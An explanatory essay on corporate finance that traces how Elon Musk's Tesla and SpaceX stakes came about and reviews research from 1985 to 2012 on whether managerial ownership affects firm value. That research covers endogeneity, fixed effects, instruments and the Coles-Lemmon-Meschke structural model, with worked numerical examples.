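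Musk has been fairly consistent about why he wants more shares. On an earnings call in July 2025, he worried that activist shareholders could easily oust him, though Fortune (2025) reports that he also accepted that the board should be able to fire him if he went "crazy". That October, according to Kirkham (2026) in *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*, he asked whether he could build an enormous "robot army" and then lose his position. His argument was about who should control the robots, and he did not claim that more shares would make him work harder.

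The company described the 2025 pay award in similar terms. In September 2025 Tesla filed an interview in which its chair, Robyn Denholm, said Musk would have to stay for at least seven and a half years before cashing in any shares he received, but could vote them immediately. She said the votes interested him more than the wealth. In an October interview, also filed by Tesla, she again put voting influence ahead of the economic interest, and her interviewer referred to her acknowledgement that Musk might well leave if shareholders rejected the award.

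That threat is a form of entrenchment that depends little on his 13% stake. A chief executive whom investors consider irreplaceable can demand more votes, which will still protect him if investors later change their minds. As an incentive, though, the award added to a stake that was already enormous. At Tesla's market value of about $1.6 trillion in November 2026, each 1% of the company was worth $16 billion.

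Shareholders approved the award in November 2025. NBR's *Tesla shareholders say yes to Elon Musk’s $1.8tr pay package* (2025) puts its maximum value at US$1 trillion (the headline figure is in New Zealand dollars). To receive all of it, Musk must meet operating goals, such as having a million robotaxis in service, and raise the company's market value nearly eightfold. He would then have about 29% of the votes. Kirkham reports that, as of early November 2026, Musk had met none of the targets.

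His stake has grown anyway, because of his 2018 pay package. A Delaware judge cancelled the package in 2024, finding that Tesla's board had conflicts of interest and had misled shareholders. The state's supreme court reversed this in December 2025, ruling that full cancellation was too severe. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克行权特斯拉2018年薪酬方案 账面收益高达1160亿美元* (2026) describes the filings that followed. On June 16, 2026, Musk exercised options on 304 million shares at $23.34 each, when the market price was $404.66. Tesla kept 17.5 million of the shares to cover the cost, so he paid no cash. His reported holding came to 19.9%, excluding 424 million shares from the 2025 award, which Tesla's corporate secretary votes in line with the other shareholders.

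Musk may soon get much more control by another route. He said in 2024 that he would be happy with two classes of shares at Tesla but had heard that this was impossible after the company's first public offering, according to the Deccan Herald. SpaceX does have two classes, and before its 2026 offering its board awarded him shares tied to goals such as a colony of a million people on Mars. He could vote those shares at once, which brought him to 85% of the votes, but he cannot have their economic value until he meets the goals.

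The two companies are now discussing a merger. Barclays analysts estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla at current values, Musk would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes. All the other shareholders together could not then outvote him. That would be well beyond what he asked for, which was enough votes to be influential but not so many that others could not overturn him.

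Tesla and SpaceX had not agreed on a merger by Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, 2026, where shareholders re-elected Musk and Denholm to the board. According to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026), Denholm said that the special committees of the two boards were making progress but might not reach an agreement. Musk says he has recused himself from the talks, although SpaceX has said that a deal would need his approval. A merger also needs the votes of half of all outstanding Tesla shares. If Musk may vote his own shares in favour, it needs only about 38% of the rest.

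## The objection that ownership is chosen, 1985 to 2001

Most large stakes result from deliberate decisions. A founder decides how much to sell, a board decides how to pay its managers, or a manager buys or sells shares. When Elon Musk asked for a larger stake in Tesla, for example, the shareholders voted on it with the company's prospects in mind. If the firm's value influences such decisions, or if something else influences both the stake and the value, the two can move together even when the stake has no effect on value. Economists call this problem endogeneity. Jensen and Warner raised it in 1988, in the same volume of the journal that carried the original study, but the argument behind it is older.

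### Why owners might choose different stakes

Demsetz (1983), in *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm*, called a firm's ownership structure the "endogenous outcome of a maximizing process". He agreed that scattered shareholders find managers hard to watch, but he doubted that companies run by their owners waste less. Suppose an owner-manager likes to work among people of his own religion and hires less productive staff for that reason. This lowers his profit, but he may think it worth the money because he spends his days with them. If he later stays at home and hires a manager with the same tastes, he still loses the profit but no longer enjoys the company. He will then demand a bigger pay cut from the manager than he would have accepted himself, or look for a different manager.

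Demsetz used the example of Henry Ford to argue that a firm with a single owner-manager is not the standard of efficiency from which other firms fall short. In his later years, Ford sacrificed profit for the pleasure of dominating his subordinates, who watched the company decline and could do nothing because he owned it. Demsetz thought a publicly held company would probably not have tolerated this for so long. The example would support an argument about entrenchment equally well.

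Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, asked what determines how concentrated ownership is. In their sample of 511 large American companies, the five largest shareholders together owned between 1.27% and 87.14% of the shares, with an average of 24.81%. They expected ownership to be less concentrated in large firms, where any given percentage costs more and ties up more of the owner's wealth. They expected it to be more concentrated in firms with unstable prices, technology or market shares, because it is harder to tell bad management from bad luck there and owners gain more from close supervision. Regulated firms should need less supervision by owners, since the regulator does some of it. Newspapers and sports teams should attract large owners who enjoy influencing opinion or winning championships. Size, unstable profits, regulation, and being in the media or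 sports industries all helped to explain the differences in ownership.

A footnote in the same article gives three examples of owners who indulged their own preferences. Share prices rose by 25% at Disney, 42% at Gulf and Western and 22% at Chock Full O'Nuts shortly after the deaths of the men who dominated them. Investors apparently disliked policies such as Walt Disney's refusal to release many of his old films to television. Three hand-picked cases are weak evidence, but they show that the stake an owner prefers can cost the other shareholders money.

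### Why good choices would leave no relation

Suppose that each firm has its own best managerial stake, m*, and loses value as the actual stake m moves away from it in either direction:

Q = A − 2(m − m*)²

Suppose one firm's best stake is 5% and another's is 30%, and A, a firm's Q at its best stake, is 1.1 for both. If each firm's owners choose the best stake, both firms have a Q of 1.1, and a regression finds no relation between ownership and value. But if the first firm had to adopt a 30% stake, its Q would fall by 2 × 0.25², or 0.125. The stake affects the value of both firms, but a regression would not show this because each firm already has its best stake.

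The prediction also requires A to be unrelated to m*. For example, if firms with valuable patents need managers with large stakes, Q will rise with ownership even though every owner has chosen perfectly.

Demsetz and Lehn found no significant relation between ownership concentration and accounting profit. Demsetz and Villalonga later explained that the earlier study's method allowed for the possibility that owners choose their stakes. Background work for that study, on 431 mining and manufacturing firms, also tested for effects in both directions. Profits appeared to affect ownership, but not the reverse.

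Morck and colleagues replied in 1988 that Demsetz and Lehn had probably found no relationship in 1985 because they fitted a straight line, which averaged out a rise and a fall. The two studies also measured different things. Demsetz and Lehn compared accounting profit with the holdings of the five largest shareholders, who are often outsiders, while Morck and colleagues compared Tobin's Q with the holdings of directors.

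The reply explains how Demsetz and Lehn could have missed a real relation between ownership and performance, but it doesn't answer the objection that owners choose their stakes. If all owners choose well, and the regression accounts for the differences between their firms, it should find no relation, whether straight or curved. If it does find a curve, then some stakes are wrong for their firms or the regression has left something out.

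### When value changes the stake

Causation may run in reverse, with the firm's performance changing the manager's stake, as Kole argued in 1996. Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia (1999), in *Understanding the Determinants of Managerial Ownership*, tested this by predicting ownership and performance from past values of both, and their results supported Kole's argument.

Demsetz and Villalonga describe two other studies from the late 1990s that estimated effects in both directions. Cho (1998) first used ownership figures from Value Line to reproduce a curve like the 1988 one. He then estimated three equations together, in which ownership, investment and Q could each depend on the other two. In these estimates, Q affected ownership, but ownership no longer affected Q. Loderer and Martin (1997) used data on acquisitions and found that insiders' holdings did not predict Q, but a higher Q predicted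 smaller holdings.

The sign of that last result is surprising because Morck and colleagues had suspected that success increases managers' stakes, which could produce the rise in Q at low stakes. If success instead leads managers to sell, it could produce the fall in Q at higher stakes without entrenchment. Both effects could occur in the same market, because a board may reward a manager with shares after a good year and the manager may sell them when the price is high.

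A hidden common cause is a different problem, which Himmelberg and colleagues thought more important. Something else affects both the managers' stake and the firm's value, and neither affects the other. The hard-to-monitor patents that Morck and colleagues mentioned are an example. They raise Q and may also be a reason to give managers a larger stake. Taking shares away from the managers would not remove the patents' value from the company's market value, and a higher share price would not make the patents harder to monitor.

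### How a hidden feature produces a false slope

Himmelberg and colleagues set out the problem in three equations. In these, m is the managers' stake, y is the managers' effort, x is a feature of the firm that researchers can measure, such as its size, and u is a feature they cannot measure, such as how well the owners monitor the managers. The Greek letters are constants that give the strength of each effect.

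m = β₁x + γ₁u + e

y = θm + β₂x + γ₂u + v

Q = δy + β₃x + γ₃u + w

The owners choose the stake with both features in mind. The managers then choose their effort, which depends on the stake and on the same two features. The firm's value depends on that effort and, once more, on the two features. The remaining terms, e, v and w, stand for chance and measurement error. Substituting the second equation into the third gives

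Q = δθm + (δβ₂ + β₃)x + (δγ₂ + γ₃)u + δv + w

The number researchers want is δθ, the effect of the stake on effort multiplied by the effect of effort on value. But they have no data on u, so its term becomes part of the regression's error. Since m also depends on u, the stake and the error move together. Their covariance, which measures how far they do so, is

γ₁(δγ₂ + γ₃)σ²

where σ² is the variance of u across firms. This is zero if the hidden feature has no effect on the stake, or no overall effect on value. Otherwise the estimated slope is wrong by this amount divided by the variance of m, or, if the regression includes x, by the part of that variance that x does not explain.

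Monitoring was one of their examples, and invented numbers make the error easy to see. Half of a group of firms have owners who monitor well. These firms need little else to restrain their managers, so they give them 10% of the shares, and their Q is 1.2. The other firms monitor poorly, give their managers 30% to compensate, and have a Q of 0.9. A regression line through the two groups has a slope of

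(0.9 − 1.2) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = −1.5

Suppose the managers' stake has no effect on Q. Let u be 1 for good monitoring and 0 for poor monitoring, with a variance of 0.25. Good monitoring lowers the stake by 0.2 and raises Q by 0.3, so the covariance between the stake and Q is −0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = −0.015. The variance of the stake is 0.01, so a regression of Q on the stake that omits monitoring would give a slope of −0.015 ÷ 0.01 = −1.5. This is close to the slope of −1.60 that Morck and colleagues reported between 5% and 25% ownership.

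The same figures would also fit if larger stakes raised Q. Suppose the true slope is +0.5 and good monitoring by itself adds 0.4 to Q. The first group's smaller stakes lower its Q by 0.1 relative to the second's, so its Q is still 0.3 higher overall and the estimated slope is still −1.5. A poorly monitored firm that relied on this estimate and cut its managers' stake from 30% to 10% would expect its Q to rise by 0.3, but its Q would fall by 0.1.

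Other hidden features bias the slope upwards. Himmelberg and colleagues discuss market power as well as intangible assets such as research. A company sheltered from competition has a high Q, and its owners may give the managers more shares because competition does little to restrain them. A researcher who doesn't know which hidden features matter most can't tell whether an ordinary regression overstates or understates the benefit of a larger stake.

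### Comparing each firm with itself

Firm fixed effects remove the influence of any hidden feature that stays the same over the years studied. The researcher subtracts each firm's own average from its yearly figures and runs the regression on what remains. For example, the managers of a well-monitored firm might own 9%, 10% and 11% in three successive years while its Q stays at 1.2, and those of a poorly monitored firm might own 29%, 30% and 31% while its Q stays at 0.9. After the subtraction, both firms have stakes of −1, 0 and +1 percentage points and a Q of zero in every year, so the estimated slope is zero instead of the false −1.5.

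The method does not remove reverse causation. If a chief executive sells shares after a good year, the stake falls as Q rises within the same firm.

Himmelberg and colleagues drew 600 companies at random from Compustat, a database of company accounts, and followed them from 1982 to 1992. By the last year 330 remained, and most of the others had merged or been acquired. They found ownership figures for about 70% of the firms, and their main regressions use 2,630 observations, each of one firm in one year. They measured managerial ownership as the shares held by top managers and directors. The sample includes many more small firms than the earlier studies did. In 1982, managers' average stake was 32% in firms with sales below $22 million and 13.4% in firms with sales above $188 million.

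They first tried to explain why managers' stakes differed. Managers owned less of firms that were larger, had more plant and equipment relative to sales, or had more volatile share prices. These measured characteristics gave an adjusted R-squared of 0.41. Adding a separate baseline for each industry raised it to 0.58, and adding one for each firm raised it to 0.88. Much of the variation in stakes therefore comes from lasting features of the firm that ordinary controls miss. Adding the firm baselines also reversed the estimated effect of research spending. More research went with smaller stakes across firms but with larger stakes within a firm, though the within-firm estimate was not quite significant.

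They then ran the 1988 regression with its breaks at 5% and 25%. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | Up to 5% | 5–25% | Above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only | 2.88 (1.34) | −0.59 (0.30) | −0.45 (0.17) |
| Controls and industry | 3.75 (1.53) | −0.15 (0.34) | −0.70 (0.22) |
| Controls and firm fixed effects | 1.62 (1.73) | −0.21 (0.39) | −0.23 (0.25) |

The ownership terms are jointly significant in the first two rows, but not with firm fixed effects (p = 0.58). The quadratic form also loses its significance with them. Himmelberg and colleagues reported the same pattern for Fortune 500 firms, for the other firms, and when they measured performance by return on assets.

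Even the first two rows only partly match the 1988 result. In both, Q rises with ownership up to 5% but falls above 25%, where Morck and colleagues had found a gentle recovery.

Himmelberg and colleagues also tested directly whether managers' stakes were related to the hidden, lasting features that affect Q. For the regression with breaks, they clearly found such a relation when they used industry baselines, with p-values of 0.004 or less. With firm fixed effects, the p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.13, depending on the controls. The evidence that ownership is endogenous is therefore good, but stronger in some versions of the test than in others.

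Errors in the data can also make a fixed-effects estimate too small. If a manager's true stake is 10% every year but the filings give 9%, 11% and 10%, all of the apparent change is error and has no relation to Q. Himmelberg and colleagues thought this was not a serious problem in their study, because changes in recorded stakes were related to changes in the firms' characteristics, as real changes would be. This shows that the changes were not all error, though some may have been.

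### The search for an instrument

An instrumental variable is a factor that changes ownership and affects firm value only through ownership. The ideal would be a lottery that gave some managers extra shares. Suppose the winners' stakes were then four percentage points larger than the losers', and the winners' firms had Qs 0.02 higher. Since winning could affect Q only through the shares, the effect of ownership would be 0.02 ÷ 0.04, a slope of 0.5. This estimate would hold even though better firms normally give larger stakes and success normally changes them, because neither affects who wins a lottery.

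Without a lottery, researchers look for a substitute in their data. In 1991, Hermalin and Weisbach used values from earlier years as instruments, and the estimated effects of ownership became larger. Himmelberg and colleagues object that this does not solve the problem if the hidden features change slowly. A firm with poor monitoring this year probably had poor monitoring last year too, so last year's figures reflect the same hidden feature. Research, advertising and profit margins are no better as instruments, because each affects Q directly.

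They settled on firm size and the volatility of the share price. Both are related to managers' stakes, and they argued that neither should affect Q once the regression includes investment, research and advertising, which stand for the firm's prospects of growth. With these instruments and a quadratic form, the hump returned:

Q = c + 6.29m − 10.8m²

where c stands for everything else in the regression. Himmelberg and colleagues put the turning point at about 0.58, or 58% ownership. But the peak of a quadratic is at −a/(2b), which gives

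6.29 ÷ (2 × 10.8) = 0.29

The figure of 0.58 is 6.29 ÷ 10.8, which leaves out the 2 in the formula for the peak, 6.29 ÷ (2 × 10.8) = 0.29. At a 58% stake, predicted Q has risen, fallen and returned to its level at zero ownership. Few firms would be beyond a peak at 58%, which fits their conclusion that Q generally rises with ownership over the range where firms are found. With the peak at 29%, the average firm in the smallest third of their 1982 sample is already past it.

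The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Predicted Q rises by about 0.92 between zero ownership and the peak, three times the rise that Morck and colleagues had found hard to believe. The quadratic regression showed no hump when it was run with the full set of controls but without instruments. Firm size and volatility were both significantly related to Q in those regressions. That doesn't prove that they affect Q directly, because a biased ownership term can also distort the results for other variables. But it is a reason to doubt that they are valid instruments for ownership.

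When Himmelberg and colleagues combined the instruments with firm fixed effects, the estimates became too imprecise to be useful. The first coefficient was −10.7 (standard error 10.6) and the second was −4.88 (standard error 10.8). They called their evidence for an effect of ownership tentative because the instruments were weak.

### Stakes that hardly move

In a 2001 reply, Xianming Zhou argued that managers' stakes differ greatly between firms but change slowly within any one of them, so a method that relies on changes within firms may find no effect even if there is one. If the true slope were −1.60, as in the 1988 study, a change of one percentage point in a manager's stake over a year would change Q by 0.016. A single piece of news can easily move a firm's Q by more than that.

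The results in the 1999 article give Zhou some support. The measured characteristics and firm fixed effects together account for 88% of the variation in stakes, so only about 12% is left for estimating an effect on value. But the fixed effects also remove much of the variation in Q that would otherwise make the estimate less precise, so the standard error for stakes up to 5% rises only from 1.53 to 1.73 when firm fixed effects replace industry ones. The estimate falls by more than half, from 3.75 to 1.62, which accounts for most of the loss of significance.

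The standard errors also show how large an effect the test could have missed. The table gives the fixed-effects estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, converted into the change in Q over the whole range of ownership.

| Range of ownership | Change in Q, 1988 study | Change in Q consistent with the fixed-effects estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | +0.31 | −0.09 to +0.25 |
| 5% to 25% | −0.32 | −0.19 to +0.11 |

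Taken at face value, the fixed-effects result rules out effects as large as those in the 1988 study but is consistent with effects half that size. It doesn't apply directly to the 1988 firms, which were much larger on average, and errors in the ownership figures would widen the range of possible effects.

Zhou's objection is hardest to answer for entrenchment, which may depend on things that change very little. A company whose founder owns 25% throughout the eleven years contributes nothing to a fixed-effects estimate of the slope. If the founder's secure position has depressed the company's value throughout, the method subtracts that loss as a permanent feature of the firm. Fixed effects therefore remove real, lasting effects of ownership along with false ones.

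### Two further attempts in 2001

In *The Endogeneity of Managerial Compensation in Firm Valuation* (2001), Palia looked for better instruments. He studied 361 firms from 1981 to 1993 and measured only the chief executive's incentives, including share options. An option's price usually moves by less than a dollar when the share price moves by a dollar, so he counted each option as the corresponding fraction of a share. A chief executive with 1% of the shares and options on another 1%, each moving by 60 cents for every dollar, would count as owning 1.6%. On this measure, average ownership was 2% and the median 0.16%.

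About 36% of the variance in these incentives (on the log scale he used) was within firms. A fixed-effects method therefore has more variation to use than one might expect from Zhou's argument, partly because incentives can change sharply when a company replaces its chief executive.

In ordinary regressions, Palia found a hump like the one McConnell and Servaes had reported, peaking at 44%, or at 47% when he compared firms within the same industry. He then combined firm fixed effects with four instruments: the volatility of the firm's share price, and the chief executive's age, years in the job and attendance at a highly ranked university. The hump disappeared, and he found no significant straight-line relation either.

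His estimates are statistically insignificant, but they still indicate how large the effect could be. The largest of the three main estimates implies that raising a chief executive's incentives from the median to 5% would increase Q by about 0.03, with an upper margin of error of about 0.07. An increase of that size would still be valuable, but it is far below the 0.31 in the 1988 study, which counted the whole board's shares.

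This depends on whether the instruments are valid, and age may not be. Share price reactions to founders' sudden deaths suggest that a chief executive's age affects how investors value a company, whatever the size of the stake. Palia's test found no sign that the instruments were related to the part of Q that his equations left unexplained. But such a test can miss a fault that all the instruments share, and three of the four are personal characteristics of the chief executive. The fourth, volatility, had no significant relation to incentives once he included firm fixed effects.

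Demsetz and Villalonga studied the stakes of managers and of the five largest shareholders in 223 firms. In an ordinary regression, Q was higher where managers owned more and lower where the largest shareholders did, the reverse of what one would expect if managers entrench themselves and large shareholders monitor them. They then used two-stage least squares, a common way of applying instruments. The first stage predicts managers' stakes from other variables, including the firm's size and risk, and the second relates Q to the predicted stakes. Neither kind of ownership now had a significant effect on Q. A higher Q, however, went with smaller managerial stakes, as Loderer and Martin had found, and Demsetz and Villalonga suggested that managers may sell when times are good.

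In the full sample, the coefficient on managers' ownership hardly changed, from 0.0298 in the ordinary regression to 0.0287 in the two-stage regression, but its standard error roughly quadrupled, from 0.014 to 0.061. The two-stage regression therefore gave no evidence that the first estimate was wrong, but the sample was too small to confirm it. Without regulated firms, the coefficient fell from 0.035 to 0.007, but its standard error nearly tripled, so the effect could still be as large as the original estimate.

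### What a missing relation means

These studies give good reason to think that part of the curve comes from differences between firms, and that a board could not expect to move along it by changing its managers' stake. This applies to both the early rise and the later fall. The instruments are too doubtful, and the changes in ownership too small, to show how much of the pattern those differences explain. Researchers later used simulations to check how well such methods recover a known effect.

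Palia takes the null result as a sign that firms have already set their chief executives' incentives correctly. The result would also be null if stakes made no difference to any firm, or if their effect was too small for the data to detect. The explanation matters because a law that imposed a single stake on every company would do real damage in the example with best stakes of 5% and 30%, but would be harmless if stakes made no difference.

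Ownership can be chosen without being good for shareholders, because the person choosing it may gain at their expense. In the earlier worked example, a manager gained by buying another 20% of the firm, while the other shareholders lost almost twice as much. Demsetz and Villalonga argue that a clearly bad ownership structure would not survive for long, because investors would profit from changing it, but the manager's new votes would help to protect the stake from those investors. The evidence that well-protected managers are harder to dismiss also does not depend on the shape of the curve.

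Himmelberg and colleagues themselves doubted that managers always hold the stake that is best for the firm, because changing it costs money. They suggested looking for large changes in ownership that the firm did not choose, such as those that follow a change in tax or regulation. They also warned that a new tax or rule can affect a firm's performance directly, which would make it no better an instrument than size or volatility.

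## A model that produces the curve without entrenchment

If owners choose each manager's stake well, hidden differences between firms must account for the curve. The studies of the 1990s gave examples of such differences but did not explain why value would rise with ownership and then fall. *Structural Models and Endogeneity in Corporate Finance* (Coles, Lemmon and Meschke, 2012) offers an explanation, using a model in which shareholders choose the firm's size and the manager's stake together and nobody is entrenched. The paper first circulated in 2002, and a later working-paper version (Coles, Lemmon and Meschke, 2007) differs from the published article in ways that affect how convincing the result is.

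They doubted the usual reading of the curve because so few firms are near its peak. In their data, value peaked where the chief executive held 20% of the firm, but the average stake was 3.3%. They estimated that raising a stake from 14.3% to 20% would add $662 million to a firm's value on average, which seemed to them far more than the change could cost. Their comparison leaves out the price of the shares. In a firm with $10 billion of equity, the extra 5.7% is worth $570 million. Few managers could pay that, and if shareholders gave them the shares, the shareholders would lose most of the gain. But if every firm's value peaks at the same stake, it is still odd that stakes vary so much.

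### The choice of size and stake

The firm's cash flow in the model is

cash flow = p·I^y·g^z + I^x·ε

Here I is the firm's assets, g is the manager's effort, measured by its cost to the manager in money, and p reflects the profit margin. The exponents y and z, both between 0 and 1, are the productivity of assets and of effort. Luck is ε, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and x sets how fast risk grows with size. A firm with twice the assets has twice the risk in dollars if x is 1, and about 1.4 times the risk if x is 0.5.

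The manager receives a fixed salary plus a fraction δ (delta) of the cash flow, which is the manager's stake. The manager bears the whole cost of the effort but receives only δ of what it adds, and so chooses

g = (z·δ·p·I^y)^(1/(1−z))

Effort rises with the stake, as in Jensen and Meckling's account. But a larger stake also exposes the manager to more luck, and a manager who dislikes risk will want a higher salary in return. The cost of this is

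(r/2)·δ²·I^(2x)·σ²

where r measures the dislike of risk. Shareholders choose I and δ to get the most cash flow after paying for the assets, the effort and the risk. There are no votes, boards or bidders in the model, so a large stake cannot protect anyone.

For most values of z, only a computer can find the best stake. With z = 0.5, there is a formula for it at any given size:

δ = 1 ÷ (1 + 2rσ² ÷ (p²·I^(2y−2x)))

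Take a firm with p = 20, y = 0.25, x = 0.5, r = 1, σ = 20 and assets of 4. Then I^(2y−2x) is 4^(−0.5), or 0.5, and

δ = 1 ÷ (1 + 800 ÷ (400 × 0.5)) = 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

| Manager's stake | Expected cash flow | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Left after paying for assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| 20% | 80 | 8 | 32 | 36 |
| 30% | 120 | 18 | 72 | 26 |
| 40% | 160 | 32 | 128 | −4 |

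Past 20%, the extra effort is worth less than the higher salary the manager demands for bearing more risk. With these numbers, 4 is also the best level of assets. If the firm had assets of 16, the manager would face more risk and the best stake would fall to 11%.

This table shows one firm at stakes it would not choose. In the model, each firm appears in the data only at its best stake, so a curve across firms must come from differences in y and z.

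### Working backwards from real firms

Because y and z can't be observed, Coles and colleagues inferred them from 8,570 yearly observations of American firms between 1993 and 2000. They measured the chief executive's stake with options included, as Palia had. They set r at 1, σ at 0.333 and x at 0.5, then found the values of y and z for which the firm's actual assets and the executive's actual stake would be the best choices. With two known figures and two unknowns, they could always find a solution, so the model's perfect fit to size and ownership is not evidence for it.

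They then calculated the Q that each firm would have if the model were true, and added some random luck. This model Q turns out to depend almost entirely on y. The median z is only 0.00001, so effort contributes hardly anything to cash flow, and shareholders add assets until the last dollar of them brings in one dollar:

p·y·I^(y−1) = 1, so Q = p·I^(y−1) = 1/y

A firm with y = 0.5 has a Q of 2, and one with y = 0.8 has a Q of 1.25. When y is high, the return on extra assets falls slowly, so the firm keeps growing until its average dollar of assets earns little more than its last one.

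Raising y by 10% from its median roughly quadruples the firm's assets and lowers its Q by 9%. It also lowers the best stake by about 5%, because a larger firm is riskier for the manager. Raising z by 10% increases the best stake by about 5% and leaves size and Q almost unchanged.

Dividing the observations into tenths by ownership shows how the two combine to bend the curve. The figures are medians from the published article.

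| Tenth by ownership | Stake | Assets ($ million) | y | z | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.13% | 11,786 | 0.680 | 0.0000001 | 1.47 |
| Fifth | 1.1% | 1,298 | 0.592 | 0.000008 | 1.69 |
| Ninth | 5.5% | 423 | 0.496 | 0.00016 | 2.03 |
| Highest | 13.7% | 540 | 0.514 | 0.00116 | 1.95 |

From the lowest tenth to the ninth, y falls and z rises. Both changes increase the best stake, and the fall in y also increases Q, so ownership and value rise together. The firms in the top tenth are slightly larger than those in the ninth. Their higher y lowers Q and by itself would reduce the best stake, but their z is seven times as high, so their managers hold much larger stakes. The curve turns down because these firms have a higher y, not because large stakes reduce their value.

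### How well the model matches the data

The working paper and the article both report a hump in the Q of real firms and a similar one in the Q the model produces, but their other results differ more. In the table, a t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and the rises in Q are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Result | 2007 version | 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in real Q | 20.09% | 20.00% |
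| Peak in model Q | 21.34% | 21.19% |
| Rise to the peak, real Q | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Rise to the peak, model Q | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Ownership and its square, with productivity terms added (t) | 1.19, −1.09 | −0.99, 0.20 |
| Ownership and its square, with model Q added (t) | 2.49, −2.99 | 0.58, −0.92 |

The last two rows come from regressions on real Q. Ownership and its square are both highly significant on their own but lose significance once the regression includes terms in y and z. Coles and colleagues conclude that y and z capture some of the forces that jointly determine ownership and value.

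The 2007 figures support this less strongly than their t-values suggest. Adding the productivity terms moved the coefficient on squared ownership further from zero, from −21.5 to −51.9. It lost significance only because its standard error grew from about 2.6 to 48, which made the test too imprecise to detect a curve. The published version is more persuasive because its coefficients, −1.49 and 1.82, no longer describe a hump, though the second still has a standard error of 9.

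Some of the improvement between the versions may come from p, which was 40 for every firm in 2007. In the published version, Coles and colleagues chose p for each industry to match its average real Q, and the values range from 5 to 400. So model Q now contains some information about real Q, which may help to explain why adding it to the regression displaces ownership in 2012 but not in 2007. Coles and colleagues report very similar results with p fixed at 40, but the 2007 version, which used that value with a higher r, produced a hump only a little over half as high as the real one.

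### How much of the result is built in

The productivity terms come from ownership itself. In the 2007 data, ranking firms by z gives almost the same order as ranking them by the chief executive's stake (correlation 0.998), and ranking them by model Q gives almost exactly the reverse of ranking them by assets (correlation −0.99). A regression that includes several functions of y and z therefore in effect includes functions of ownership and size, so ownership unsurprisingly adds little to them.

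The same problem weakens a check on whether the inferred values are plausible. Effort appears most productive relative to assets in recreation (which includes films) and business services, and least productive in utilities, which seems plausible. But across industries this ratio follows the typical chief executive's stake almost exactly, so the check mostly reflects the fact that chief executives own larger shares of film companies than of power companies.

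The correlation between the model's Q and firms' actual Q, 0.34 in the published version, is better evidence because the model was not fitted to individual firms' Qs. Even this correlation may partly reflect smaller firms having higher Qs.

The hump also depends on x, which sets how risk grows with size. Coles and colleagues estimate x at between 0.4 and 0.6 for their sample, but at 0.75 for the much wider set of firms in Compustat. In the 2007 version, with r at 4, raising x to 0.75 removes the hump, and value rises with ownership at an increasing rate. In the published version, the hump remains when x is 0.75, with its peak at 25.6%, and disappears only when x reaches 1. Coles and colleagues also report a hump there with r at 4 and x at 0.75, the combination that removed it in 2007. They see this flexibility as a strength because studies of different samples have found different curves,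 but it also makes the model harder to refute.

A more basic difficulty is that the fitted managers exert very little effort. The model's amounts are in millions of dollars, so in the fifth decile of firms, where assets are about $1.3 billion, the median effort of 0.00021 costs the manager about $210. This follows partly from the low risk the model assumes. With x at 0.5 and σ at 0.333, luck at such a firm has a standard deviation of √1,298 × 0.333, or about $12 million, which is less than 1% of its assets. But 0.333 is the typical yearly volatility of share prices, and shares worth $1 billion with that volatility would have a standard deviation of $333 million. If managers face as little risk as the model assumes, a 1% stake can be the best choice only if their effort hardly matters.

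At the top tenth's median values, halving the manager's stake would reduce the firm's expected cash flow by less than 0.1%. The fitted model therefore produces the curve with no entrenchment and almost no incentive effect. The curve comes mainly from firm size, since assets fall as ownership rises, except at the very top, and smaller firms have higher Qs. Page (2011) estimated a different model in *CEO ownership and firm value* and found that chief executives' effort was an important part of firm value.

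The model shows that entrenchment is unnecessary to explain the curve, but the results are not evidence against entrenchment because the model does not include it as a rival explanation. In the 2007 version, Coles and colleagues acknowledge that a formal test against a model such as Stulz's would have to include entrenchment or a taste for perquisites, and they suggest adding a measure of how much managers like running a large firm. A manager with 30% of the votes who expanded the company for prestige would also have a large stake, more assets and a lower Q than his peers, and their method would attribute this to a high y and a high z.

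### Testing the standard remedies on data with a known answer

The model can also be used to test statistical remedies, even if it isn't true. In real data, we don't know the true effect of ownership on firm value, so we can't tell whether a control variable or a set of fixed effects has removed a false relation. In data generated by the model, we know the hump is false because y and z produce all of it and no firm could gain by moving along it. A remedy that works should therefore make the hump disappear.

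Coles and colleagues tried the usual ones on model Q. The t-values are in brackets, and the last column again follows from the coefficients.

| Remedy | Ownership | Ownership squared | Rise in Q to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.56 (9.49) | −20.21 (−7.65) | 0.91 |
| Control for sales | 2.72 (5.14) | −6.05 (−3.75) | 0.30 |
| Control for assets | 0.59 (1.25) | −1.40 (−1.05) | 0.06 |
| Firm fixed effects | 3.43 (3.05) | −5.28 (−2.50) | 0.56 |
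| Fixed effects, sales, debt, research and advertising | 1.79 (2.41) | −2.96 (−1.99) | 0.27 |
| Instruments based on z | 3.28 (5.10) | −8.10 (−5.25) | 0.33 |
| Several functions of the true y and z | 0.01 (1.26) | 0.08 (0.90) | No hump |

Most of the remedies shrink the false hump without removing it. A researcher who used fixed effects and four controls would still find a significant peak at about 30% ownership. Controlling for the true y and z removes the hump only if they enter the regression in the right functional form. When they entered as linear terms, the ownership coefficients stayed significant and changed sign.

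Assets work well as a control because model Q is nearly a function of assets. Controlling for assets also makes the hump in real Q statistically insignificant, but that result is harder to interpret, because if entrenched managers build larger firms, holding assets constant hides part of the harm they do to firm value. The 2007 version has almost the same coefficients for this regression on real Q but smaller standard errors, so the squared term is still significant.

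Fixed effects fail here partly because the inferred y and z change every year. But these values are inferred by assuming that every change in a stake is a response to a change in productivity. If a chief executive sells shares to pay for a divorce, the inferred z falls. The real hidden features may be steadier, so fixed effects may work better in practice than they do here.

The same regressions on real Q support Zhou's warning about fixed effects. With controls, the ownership coefficients are 3.19 and −7.00 using industry baselines and 3.25 and −6.81 using firm fixed effects, but only the industry-baseline estimates are significant. The estimated hump is practically the same size in both, so the fixed-effects estimates are insignificant only because their standard errors are larger. A researcher who saw only the fixed-effects result might wrongly conclude that the hump had disappeared.

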